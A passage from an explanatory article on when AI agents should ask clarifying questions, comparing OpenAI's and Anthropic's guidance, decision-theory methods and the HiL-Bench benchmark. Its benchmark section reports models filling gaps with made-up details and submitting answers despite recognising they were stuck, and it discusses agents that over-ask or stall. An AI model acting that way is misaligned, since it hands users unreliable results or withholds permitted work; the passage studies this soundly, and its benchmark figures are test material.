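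| A user has pre-approved a supplier's recurring invoices under 5,000 dollars, and the bank details change | Stop, although the amount is within the limit |
| A user who asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets wants a chocolate cake | Ask once, and order if the user confirms the exception |
| The same user wants cupcakes for a child's school class | Order without asking |

In the pad Thai case, thezvi quotes two answers that OpenAI marks as bad. In one, the agent ignores the allergy. In the other, it adds an allergy note without asking and tells the user afterwards that it ordered the dish without peanuts. OpenAI objects that the second answer fails to respect the context in which the user gave the information. By the time the user finds out, the restaurant has the medical detail, and cancelling the meal would not take it back. Telling the user afterwards is therefore not enough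 when a choice has an effect that nobody can undo.

The invoice case shows a limit of advance permission. The user approved payments to a known supplier, but with a new account number, the money may no longer go to that supplier. Clubic notes that fraudsters posing as suppliers often begin by asking for such a change. A fixed gate that checks only the amount would let the payment through.

#### Who can switch the rules off

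OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. Nobody outside the company can override root-level rules, while users and developers can explicitly override user-level ones. The rule on controlling side effects was at root level in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition moves it to user level, as Infobae and thezvi report. thezvi regrets the change but cites an assessment generated by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

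In the seals example, a manager can write "just buy them, refundable or not" and the agent may take that as permission. The firm that built the agent could give a similar instruction that the manager might never see. So even a manager who has read the Model Spec needs to know how the firm has configured the agent.

### Anthropic: judgment more than rules

Anthropic starts by weighing rules against judgment. It argues that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard to manipulate, but that they can't anticipate every situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly. The company generally prefers to cultivate judgment, and compares Claude to experienced senior professionals whom people trust to work without a checklist. It thinks firm rules make the most sense where errors are serious enough to make predictability critical, where judgment may not be robust enough,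 or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

The same trade-off exists between fixed gates and pauses that the model chooses. A manager could rely on a rule such as "always ask before spending money", but couldn't be sure in advance which orders an agent with good judgment would ask about.

Anthropic is also cautious about narrow rules because of how training might generalise. It suggests that a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a rule that forces questions could produce an agent that asks so that the manager shares the blame. Anthropic describes this as its current understanding of training, and its example is hypothetical, so the argument is a reason to test such rules before relying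 on them but does not show that they have this effect.

Anthropic says helpfulness means more than "naive instruction-following". It includes care for people's deeper interests and intentions, and Anthropic rejects help that hedges everything and refuses when in doubt. This counts against the purchasing agent reading "order twelve seals" as permission to buy the cheapest seals regardless of delivery date, and equally against it asking the manager about every open detail.

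Anthropic says Claude should not undermine appropriately authorised people when they act as a check on it, for instance when they tell it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic ranks this above Claude's other priorities because training might have given a model mistaken beliefs or harmful values that the model can't detect. According to Infobae, OpenAI's 2026 edition adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. If the manager says "stop" while the agent is comparing offers, both companies want it to stop. This guidance doesn't settle what the agent should do about a missing delivery date, because nobody has given it an instruction about that.

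### How the two approaches compare

OpenAI and Anthropic both want a model to work out the purpose of an ambiguous request before it acts. OpenAI also tells agents to settle the most consequential uncertainties when agreeing the scope, then work without further interruption. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment in each case. thezvi describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of duties and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the latest revision may have widened this difference.

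Under both approaches, an agent has more reason to stop when the stakes are high. For OpenAI, irreversibility is the main reason for an agent to be careful, while Anthropic's argument for firm rules depends on how severe an error would be. An irreversible action can still be trivial. Buying a non-refundable pack of screws for four euros, for example, is hardly worth a question under either approach.

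OpenAI's warning about irreversible costs concerns those that arise from a misunderstanding, so it doesn't clearly cover harm from delay, such as a filling line that stops because the agent waited too long. Elsewhere, the 2025 edition lists speed, along with cost and quality, among the preferences that the agent should clarify when practical. If uncertainty remains, the agent should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoid significant risks that the user hasn't approved.

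While it waits for an answer, an OpenAI agent can continue with work that the scope already covers. Anthropic dislikes help that refuses when in doubt, which suggests that Claude, too, should continue with whatever doesn't depend on the date. Every OpenAI scope must also include a *shutdown timer*, after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The timer keeps a forgotten agent from spending money weeks later, but it doesn't pass the unanswered question to anyone else.

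### The seals, with and without a refund

Suppose first that both suppliers allow free cancellation for two days. The 900-euro order best meets OpenAI's test of being acceptable across plausible scenarios, because seals that arrive in four days are useful whether the pumps need them next week or next month. If 900 euros is within the agreed budget, the agent can place the order and write: "I assumed the pumps need these soon. If three weeks is early enough, tell me by noon tomorrow and I'll switch to the 600-euro offer."

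The 600-euro order is just as easy to cancel, but it is a worse guess. If the pumps need the seals within a week and the manager doesn't read the message until the fifth day, a refund won't make up for the five lost days. An experienced buyer would probably see this, so Anthropic's approach should lead to the same choice, though less predictably.

Now suppose neither order is refundable. A wrong guess would waste 300 euros if the agent buys the fast seals unnecessarily, and perhaps 600 if it buys seals that arrive too late. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should ask first and have the order ready to send as soon as the manager replies. Anthropic's reasoning also favours asking, since the manager can probably answer in a few seconds and the agent can't recover the money. But losing a few hundred euros is hardly the kind of severe error for which Anthropic recommends firm rules, so the decision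 to ask would depend on the particular order. A fixed approval step would make more sense for a non-refundable pump priced at 60,000 euros.

### Asking first or acting reversibly

The best argument for asking first is that the agent is in a poor position to judge whether its own guess is harmless. It doesn't know why the manager wants the seals, and the manager has to deal with the consequences if the guess is wrong. A flagged assumption is also easier to overlook than a question. Being able to cancel doesn't help much if someone reads the message after the deadline.

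Guesses also build on one another. If the agent assumes a delivery date and books a fitter for the day after, and the fitter's firm charges for changes, cancelling the seals no longer undoes everything, even though each step looked reversible when the agent took it. A question at the start would have been less trouble for the manager than undoing the whole sequence.

One argument for acting without asking is that, as OpenAI points out, users who repeatedly have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. They are then less likely to answer an important question carefully. Many questions are also unnecessary because the answer is already available. In an example reported by Clubic, the model should remember the names of a client's three restaurants from earlier conversations instead of asking which company the marketing plan is for.

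Acting also works better than asking when the manager doesn't reply, provided the agent picks the right reversible option. If the manager reads nothing for a week, the cancellable 900-euro order costs at most 300 euros too much and the plant has its seals, whereas an unread question would leave it without any. For this to work, the agent has to state its assumption prominently, the order has to stay cancellable until the manager is likely to have read the message, and the result has to be tolerable if the manager never reads it. A cancellable order for the fast seals can realistically meet these conditions, and I expect most managers would prefer it to a stalled purchase.

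Neither argument settles what to do when the order is non-refundable and waiting could also do harm. thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details fits this criticism, since any careful bookkeeper would stop there. A harder example would have a non-refundable order, pumps due to fail on Friday and a manager on a long flight. The agent would have to compare the likely harm from a wrong purchase with the likely harm from waiting.

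## Theory: when asking is worth its cost

Decision theory can be used to compare the harm from a wrong guess with the burden of asking, including the person's effort and any delay. Its basic measure is the *expected value of perfect information*, which is how much better the result would be, on average, if the agent learned the missing fact for certain before acting. An agent should ask when this value exceeds the burden of asking. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Horvitz applied similar reasoning to programs that interrupt their users.

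### What the manager's answer is worth

Suppose that neither order for the seals is refundable, and that the purchasing agent sees a 30% chance that the pumps need the seals within a week. If they do and the seals take three weeks, the filling line stops, at a cost of 2,000 euros. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Order | Cost if needed within a week (30%) | Cost if three weeks is soon enough (70%) | Average cost |
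|---|---|---|---|
| 600-euro seals | 2,600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 900-euro seals | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Whichever is right, after an answer | 900 | 600 | 690 |

Without an answer, the agent's best choice is to buy the fast seals for 900 euros. With an answer, it spends 690 euros on average, so the answer is worth 210 euros. If a minute of the manager's time costs five euros, the agent should ask.

An answer's value depends on whether it could change the order. If only one supplier had the seals and the plant had to buy them anyway, the date would be just as uncertain but the answer would be worth nothing. For the same reason, an agent's confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask. With the numbers above, an agent that is 98% sure three weeks is soon enough should still ask, because the answer is worth 34 euros, but a rule that lets the agent proceed at 90% confidence would skip the question.

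Some researchers rate questions by *information gain*, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's usefulness by its effect on uncertainty about the user's goal. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty is greatest when both answers are equally likely. The manager's answer is worth 150 euros when the chance of urgency is 50%, but it is worth most, 255 euros, when the chance is 15%, because the two orders then have the same average cost.

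Real answers are imperfect, and if the manager is wrong one time in ten, the value of an answer falls from 210 to 138 euros. Delay can make an answer worthless. Suppose the manager is on a long flight and will land too late for even the fast seals to arrive within the week. Waiting for the answer then costs 1,200 euros on average, while buying the fast seals now costs 900, so the agent should buy them and flag its assumption.

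The weak point is the 30%, because it is the agent's own estimate. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of urgency at one in a thousand values the answer at 1.70 euros and orders the slow seals without asking. An agent that hasn't noticed that the date matters won't do the calculation at all.

### Questions about the fields of a tool call

An agent usually acts by filling in the fields of a tool call, such as product, quantity and delivery speed. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, calculate the value of a question from these fields. They want to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the language model's predictions. They first described their program, SAGE-Agent, in a 2025 preprint.

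1. A language model proposes possible tool calls and marks the fields it can't fill.
2. The program gives each field a certainty. This is 1 if the field has a definite value, one divided by the number of remaining options if it doesn't, and close to zero if the options are unlimited. Multiplying these numbers gives the certainty of the whole call.
3. The language model writes candidate questions. For each, the program calculates how far an answer would raise the certainty of the best call on average, and subtracts a penalty if the agent has already asked about the same field.
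4. The agent asks the question with the highest score and uses the answer to rule out options. It repeats the process until one call is certain enough, no remaining question scores high enough, or it has used up its allowance of questions.

Suppose the supplier's form requires a choice between two delivery speeds and four kinds of packaging, and the manager has specified neither. There are eight possible orders, each with a certainty of 1/8. An answer about speed would leave four orders and raise the certainty of each to 1/4, while an answer about packaging would leave two and raise it to 1/2. SAGE-Agent would therefore ask about packaging first. Its calculation counts only whether the call matches what the user wanted, so it treats the wrong box and a stopped filling line as equally bad. A developer could weight each mistake by the harm it does, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

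Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on 716 tasks in areas such as travel booking and stock trading, with a language model playing the user. On ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best of four alternatives got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. Part of the reduction comes from the penalty for returning to the same field, which cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% in a smaller comparison, with little effect on accuracy. But SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed, when it should have asked none. The alternatives asked between 2.10 and 2.94 on these requests.

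### Putting a price on the user's effort

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, include both the stakes and the effort of answering. The agent holds a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. *V(b)* is the expected benefit of the best action under that belief, and *c* is the cost to the user of one question. For a question *q*:

net value of *q* = (expected *V* after the answer) − *V(b)* − *c*

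The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value. A language model estimates the beliefs, predicts how the user might answer, and re-estimates the beliefs for each possible answer. The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only in combination.

One experiment varied the stakes by giving the agent one point for identifying an animal from a list of 100, and ten points for identifying a patient's disease from a list of 15. The agent lost 0.05 points for each question in both tasks. In the medical task, it kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. The formula should produce this behaviour, because the same gain in certainty is worth ten times as many points in the medical task.

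Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It had no threshold to tune, whereas Dong and colleagues tried several settings for the alternatives and used the best one for comparison. But the method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and medical task, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative at a penalty of 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not, on average, lose points by asking, so this agent probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probability estimates were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

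The cost of a question is also an assumption. The experimenters chose one figure for every question, although the fifth message during a pump repair probably annoys a manager more than the first. Dong and colleagues call modelling mental effort a major open problem and suggest research with real users to refine their figure. Until someone does this, a company that uses the formula to decide how often an agent should ask has to guess the cost.

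### Searching, working or asking

Neither method allows for the agent finding the answer itself or the person being away. Wang and colleagues (October 2026) include both possibilities. They divide time into periods, each long enough for one search of the records or one unit of *independent work*, which doesn't depend on the missing fact. In every period the agent can search, work or wait, and it can also send its question. It sends the question before it knows whether the person is available. The question stays open until the person answers it or the agent withdraws it after finding the answer.

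| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *w* | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished |
| *a* | Probability that the person is available in a given period |
| *c* | Cost of one search |
| κ | Cost of sending a question, i.e. of the interruption |
| η | Cost of the person's time in answering |
| *p* | Probability that the records contain the fact |
| α | Probability that one search finds the fact if the records contain it |
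| *k* | Number of searches that have failed so far |

A failed search makes it less likely that the fact is there at all. After *k* failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is

*q(k)* = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ]

The numerator is the probability that the fact is in the records, *k* searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that *k* searches fail, either because the fact isn't there or because the agent missed it.

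Consider first an agent that has finished its independent work and lacks only the fact. Wang and colleagues prove that it can follow two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One determines when it sends the question. The other determines when it stops searching while the question is open. A waiting agent should search again, if the person is unavailable, as long as

*q(k)* × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

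The bracket contains what a successful search saves: the person's time, plus the cost of waiting for them, which takes 1/*a* periods on average.

In their example, *w* = η = 1, *a* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5. A successful search then saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, so another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above one in thirty.

| Failed searches | Chance that the next search succeeds | Search again while waiting? | Highest κ at which the agent asks now |
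|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | Yes | 1.60 |
| 1 | 21.4% | Yes | 3.06 |
| 2 | 13.6% | Yes | 5.96 |
| 3 | 7.9% | Yes | 11.72 |
| 4 | 4.3% | Yes | 23.00 |
| 5 | 2.2% | No | 46.13 |

The last column follows from a similar comparison. Searching once at the start before asking adds about 0.48 to the expected cost, excluding κ, mainly through delay. The search has a 30% chance of making the question unnecessary, which would save κ. Searching first is therefore worthwhile only if 30% of κ exceeds 0.48, so κ must be above 1.60.

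If κ, the cost of sending a question, is 1.5, the agent should ask at once and keep searching until the person replies or five searches have failed. If κ is 8, it should ask after three failed searches. If κ is 60, it should ask only after six. That is one more search than it would make with a question already awaiting a reply, because a successful search would still avoid the cost of sending. For the purchasing agent, a low κ might represent a chat message the manager can read at any time, and a high κ a call that takes the manager out of a meeting.

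### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early, even though it can keep itself busy while it searches. They assume that a single search settles whether the records contain the fact (α = 1), and set *w* = κ = η = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5. Suppose there is an even chance that the records show how soon the pumps need the seals.

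If the purchasing agent has nothing else to do, searching first costs 3.10 on average and asking first costs 3.30, so it should search. If it still has to calculate the total price of each offer, including freight, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55, so it should ask. Asking first is better in this case because the manager may answer while the agent does the calculation, whereas searching first would delay it. Asking first also raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

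Asking first works here because the agent can search while the manager is away and withdraw the question if it finds the date. If it couldn't withdraw the question, asking first would cost 4.00, and searching first would be better at 3.60. Letting the agent withdraw questions therefore lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. It also makes the manager more likely to have to answer (75% instead of 50%), because the agent now asks before searching, and half the time the manager is there to answer right away.

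The saving is only just over 1%, and the switch from searching first to asking first occurs only in a narrow range of *p*, from 0.42 to 0.525 for the extra work and from about 0.37 to 0.525 for the option to withdraw. However, when agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of independent work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined. Being able to withdraw questions lowered the cost in every setting and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore prefer the arrangement with the higher cost.

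### Several agents, one person

When several agents share one person, deciding which question to answer first is a scheduling problem. If the agents can no longer find answers by searching and have no work left that doesn't depend on those answers, the best solution is to answer the questions in order of how much harm each period of delay does, starting with the greatest. When agents can still search, no such ranking always works.

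Wang and colleagues prove this with three orders. The manager is always available and answers one question per period. One search is enough to establish whether the records contain the answer.

- Order A costs 4 per period of delay, and the records contain its answer with a probability of 75%.
- Order B costs 1 per period, with a probability of 10%.
- Order C costs 0.5 per period, and only the manager can answer its question.

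When only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. B's agent searches in the meantime, and if it fails, a short wait for B adds little to that cost. When C is also waiting, the manager should answer B first, because the expected total cost is then 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free for C. If the manager answered A first, B and C would probably both still need an answer.

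The right order has reversed even though nothing about A or B has changed. A score that each agent calculates from its own task therefore can't always rank the questions correctly, so an inbox that sorts them by the urgency each agent reports will sometimes show the manager the wrong question first.

Calculating the best plan quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the *Pairwise Coordination Policy*. For every pair of tasks, it calculates how much more they cost when they share one person than when each has its own. Suppose two tasks both need the manager, have no independent work left and cost 4 and 1 per period. The task that costs 1 should wait. If the manager is available half the time, it waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the total cost. The policy adds these amounts for all pairs to the cost of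 each task alone, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total. This plan is optimal when at most two facts are missing. Once no search can succeed, it costs at most twice the minimum.

The main test used 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, small enough to calculate the lowest possible cost.

| Rule | Average excess over the lowest possible cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
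| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each task planned as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from weighing a search against a question within each task. Accounting for the other tasks adds little when there are three or four, but more as the number grows. In simulations with 48 tasks, the pairwise policy had a 12.1% lower cost on average than planning each task separately. The cost of always asking the most urgent question was 6.3% above the minimum when the person was always available, and 60.1% above it when they were available a quarter of the time.

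Wang and colleagues also ran a case study in which a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, handled four purchases at a time. For each purchase, it had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could meet an unstated delivery limit. It extracted current quotes from a list that also contained outdated ones, calculated the full costs, and looked for the limit in packets of documents that included misleading drafts. It made all 640 supplier choices correctly, recognised the limit in all 91 packets that contained it, and rejected the 276 packets that didn't.

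The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other rules in one. Its largest average saving over planning each task separately was 11.2%, when the person was rarely available and search costs were high. A search that cost 1.5 and succeeded 24% of the time wasn't worthwhile for one purchase alone, but success also freed the person for the other three purchases. Each setting had only ten sets of purchases, and the savings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points. The model had predicted a similar average saving of 9.4%.

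The policy, not the language model, decided when to ask, and a script simulated the person. The case study therefore supports the scheduling method but isn't evidence that agents can judge when they need help.

The theory also assumes that the agents know all the probabilities. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy wrong probabilities, its average excess cost stayed below 1%, but the worst case rose to 10.3%. When the estimate of how often the person was available was too low, planning each task separately worked better than the policy. The theory further assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the person answers at most one question per period, although real managers often clear several in one sitting.

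The model's most important omission for the purchasing agent is the option to act on a guess, such as buying the cancellable 900-euro seals and flagging the assumption. Dong and colleagues allow the agent to act on its best guess, but not to search the records or wait for a person who is away. A complete rule for the seals would have to include all of these options.

### Limiting missed requests

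Each of these methods needs a cost for asking. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), the user instead limits how often the agent may fail to seek help that would have been useful. "Support" here can come from a person, a tool or another source of information. The *missed-support error* is the share of cases in which the agent acts alone, among those in which support would have improved its output. If the manager's answer would have improved 40 of 200 orders, a limit of 10% allows the agent to skip the question on four of those 40. The agent should ask as rarely as possible within that limit.

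Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule is to seek support whenever the probability that it would help exceeds a threshold. The difficulty is finding the threshold, because when the agent buys without asking, nobody learns whether an answer would have improved the order. Their algorithm therefore asks some questions at random. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent drafts an order, and a score estimates how likely the manager's answer is to improve it.
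2. If the score is above the current threshold, the agent asks. If it is below, the agent still asks with a small fixed probability, say 10%.
3. When the manager answers, the software compares the orders with and without the answer. If the answer didn't help, the threshold stays where it is.
4. If the answer helped and the score was above the threshold, the threshold rises slightly, so the agent asks less. If the answer helped although the score was below the threshold, the threshold falls sharply. The software gives this case ten times the weight, because it would have missed about nine similar ones.

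The same answers can be used to train the score. A better score reduces the number of questions, but the limit on missed requests holds even when the score is poor.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about which orders come in or how good the agent is. With probability 1 − δ, the missed-support error stays below the chosen limit plus a margin. The largest part of this margin is usually √(8 ln(4/δ) / (μ*N*)), where μ is the probability of a random question and *N* is the number of cases in which support would have helped. With μ = 10% and δ = 5%, this term is 59 percentage points after 1,000 such cases and 6 after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore nearly useless for a single bottling plant, but it could be useful to a company that runs the same agent for thousands of customers. In the experiments, however, the measured error settled at the limit.

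Those experiments covered four applications. An agent could request further findings while diagnosing patients, run database queries while answering questions about tables, learn where objects were while planning household tasks, or get a hint from a stronger reasoner while solving hard mathematics problems. Kiyani and colleagues tested each application with Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they let each model decide for itself when to seek support, then set the algorithm's error limit to match the resulting error rate.

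At the same error rate, the algorithm asked for support less often in all 12 combinations of model and task when it learned its score from the text of the request, and in 11 of 12 when it started from the model's stated confidence and learned corrections. Using stated confidence alone gave erratic results. On the table questions, Qwen's confidence led to far more requests than letting the model decide. These models could use help well once they had it, but were poor at recognising when they needed it.

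The method counts every missed request equally, so a skipped question about a pack of screws uses up as much of the limit as one about a 60,000-euro pump. A company would need a separate limit for expensive orders. The software would also ask the manager about randomly chosen orders that it had classified as safe, and careless answers would shift the threshold.

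## Benchmarks: whether agents ask at the right moments

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. Most benchmarks for agents give complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses a detail correctly scores the same as one that asks for it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes HiL-Bench, a test that distinguishes guessing from asking. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released the test in April 2026. HiL-Bench removes facts that a task requires or makes them unclear, gives the agent a tool for asking a person, and records what the agent asks and whether its result is right.

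### Gaps that an agent can't guess

The 300 tasks come in equal parts from two older benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, which involves changing the code of real software projects, and BIRD, which involves writing SQL database queries. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that the best models could solve about 85% of the time with complete information, so that most failures would come from missing facts. Trained annotators then added three to five *blockers* to each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap or contradiction that prevents correct completion until someone resolves it.

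| Type of blocker | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 476 | A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how short a quick stop is |
| Ambiguous request | 408 | A query must cover "countries in the Middle East", and users differ on which countries belong |
| Contradictory information | 247 | A request for figures on northern California schools names schools in the south |

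Each blocker has one exact answer, stored where the agent can't read it. The annotators had to make every blocker realistic, keep its answer from giving away any other blocker's answer, and rule out guessing. For example, an unstated number of retries doesn't count, because an experienced developer would try three.

Trinh and colleagues checked this by running the tasks without the question tool and keeping only those that reference models passed at most 5% of the time. They also required at least one model to reach a pass rate close to 90% when given all the answers. Human auditors reviewed each task five or six times.

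The missing delivery date for the pump seals would probably fail these checks, because the purchasing agent has only two offers to choose from and a guess has a fair chance of being right. HiL-Bench therefore covers gaps that an agent has almost no chance of guessing correctly. It is less informative about the many gaps at work where guessing is tempting because it often succeeds.

Most of the blockers become visible only after the agent starts work. For instance, it may have to read the database's description before it can see that any of seven columns could hold the "overall" rating. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the question tool but no access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

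A tool simulates the person who answers the agent's questions. It uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers several blockers gets the answer to only one.

### Ask-F1

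HiL-Bench scores the questions separately from the result. *Question precision* is the share of an agent's questions that target a real blocker, and *blocker recall* is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. An agent could get perfect precision by asking a single safe question, or very high recall by asking about everything. *Ask-F1* combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

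Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5% (2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88).

The formula becomes simpler if each useful question resolves a different blocker. With *k* blockers, *n* questions and *h* useful questions, precision is *h*/*n* and recall is *h*/*k*, which gives

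Ask-F1 = 2*h* / (*n* + *k*)

In the example, this is 8/55, again 14.5%. Every wasted question adds one to the denominator. If the agent had asked only the four useful questions, it would have scored 8/9, or 89%.

This version also shows that one more question raises the expected score if its chance of hitting a blocker is greater than *h*/(*n* + *k*), which is half the current Ask-F1. For example, an agent that has asked two questions and hit two of five blockers has a score of 57%, so a third question raises its expected score if the chance of a hit is above about 29%. Under decision theory, the threshold would depend on the harm from a wrong guess and the burden of answering. Ask-F1 includes neither, so a question about a label's colour counts as much as one about a payment.

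### Results from April 2026

Trinh and colleagues measured task success as *pass@3*, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of three attempts. The figures below are from their main results table. The body of the paper gives slightly different best scores, 38% on SQL and 12% on software.

| Model and domain | Pass@3, all facts given | Pass@3, must ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
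|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
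| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

All four models could complete most of the tasks when they were given the facts, but failed most of them when they had to identify what was missing. They did worse on software than on SQL. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with a common pattern instead of recognising it. A database query depends more on a company's own definitions, so the model has fewer common patterns to fill the gap with.

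Pass@3 makes the shortfall look larger than blocker recall does, because a task fails if a single blocker stays unresolved. If Claude resolved each of the four blockers in a SQL task independently with a probability of 61.2%, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. It would then succeed at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 39.3%. A model that resolves about 61% of blockers can therefore still fail most tasks. In practice, some unresolved blockers do less damage than others, and a query with one wrong definition may still be useful to someone who knows which definition to check.

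#### How the model families failed

The models also differed in how they failed. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 each asked between one and two questions per task. Their precision was above 50%, so their questions were fairly good, but they usually didn't notice that they needed to ask. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called `economic_resilience` as its measure of "stable economic conditions", although according to the background documents that column did not exist in the database.

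Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, and nearly two thirds of them did not address a blocker. It often detected that something was wrong, but its questions were too broad to get the fact it needed. Claude asked between four and five questions per task on both SQL and software. Its questions worked reasonably well on SQL, but only about a quarter of its software questions addressed a blocker.

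*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a post on Scale's blog, reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The figure comes from only 20 failures on SQL tasks, in runs where Claude had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, Claude did this in eight of 20 failures (40%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) for GPT-5.3-Codex. These samples are too small to establish a difference between the models. The post's manual review better supports a narrower claim, that Claude was the only model to state explicitly that a task was infeasible.

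An agent that notices it is stuck but doesn't ask needs a different remedy from one that doesn't notice. If the purchasing agent writes in its working notes that it doesn't know the delivery date, its software could search the notes for these remarks and turn them into questions. That wouldn't help if the agent wrote "three weeks" without noticing that it was guessing.

### Training a model to ask

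Trinh and colleagues then tested whether training could improve these habits. They trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available model much smaller than the leading ones, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward. Each question that identified a blocker added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received the share of blockers it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75.

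This reward encourages a model to ask fairly freely. In a task with four blockers, a useful question adds 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted one subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful.

The model trained on 120 tasks in one domain, and Trinh and colleagues tested it on 30 other tasks. Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved also improved. A model trained only on SQL asked better questions on software tasks too, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

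Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, not just rules about SQL. The transfer between domains is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that the model memorised which database terms need a definition. But the tasks in both domains contain three to five blockers and use the same question tool, with the same simulated person answering. A model could therefore do better in both by learning that asking a few narrow questions always helps in this setting.

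Every HiL-Bench task on which agents can ask has at least three blockers, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent asks nothing when nothing is missing. Adding tasks with complete requests would help to distinguish agents that ask out of habit from those that judge when a question is needed. SAGE-Agent, the question-selecting program described in the section on theory, asked roughly one question per task even when the request contained everything, a fault that would not be visible in HiL-Bench scores.

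### From 28% to 80% in four months

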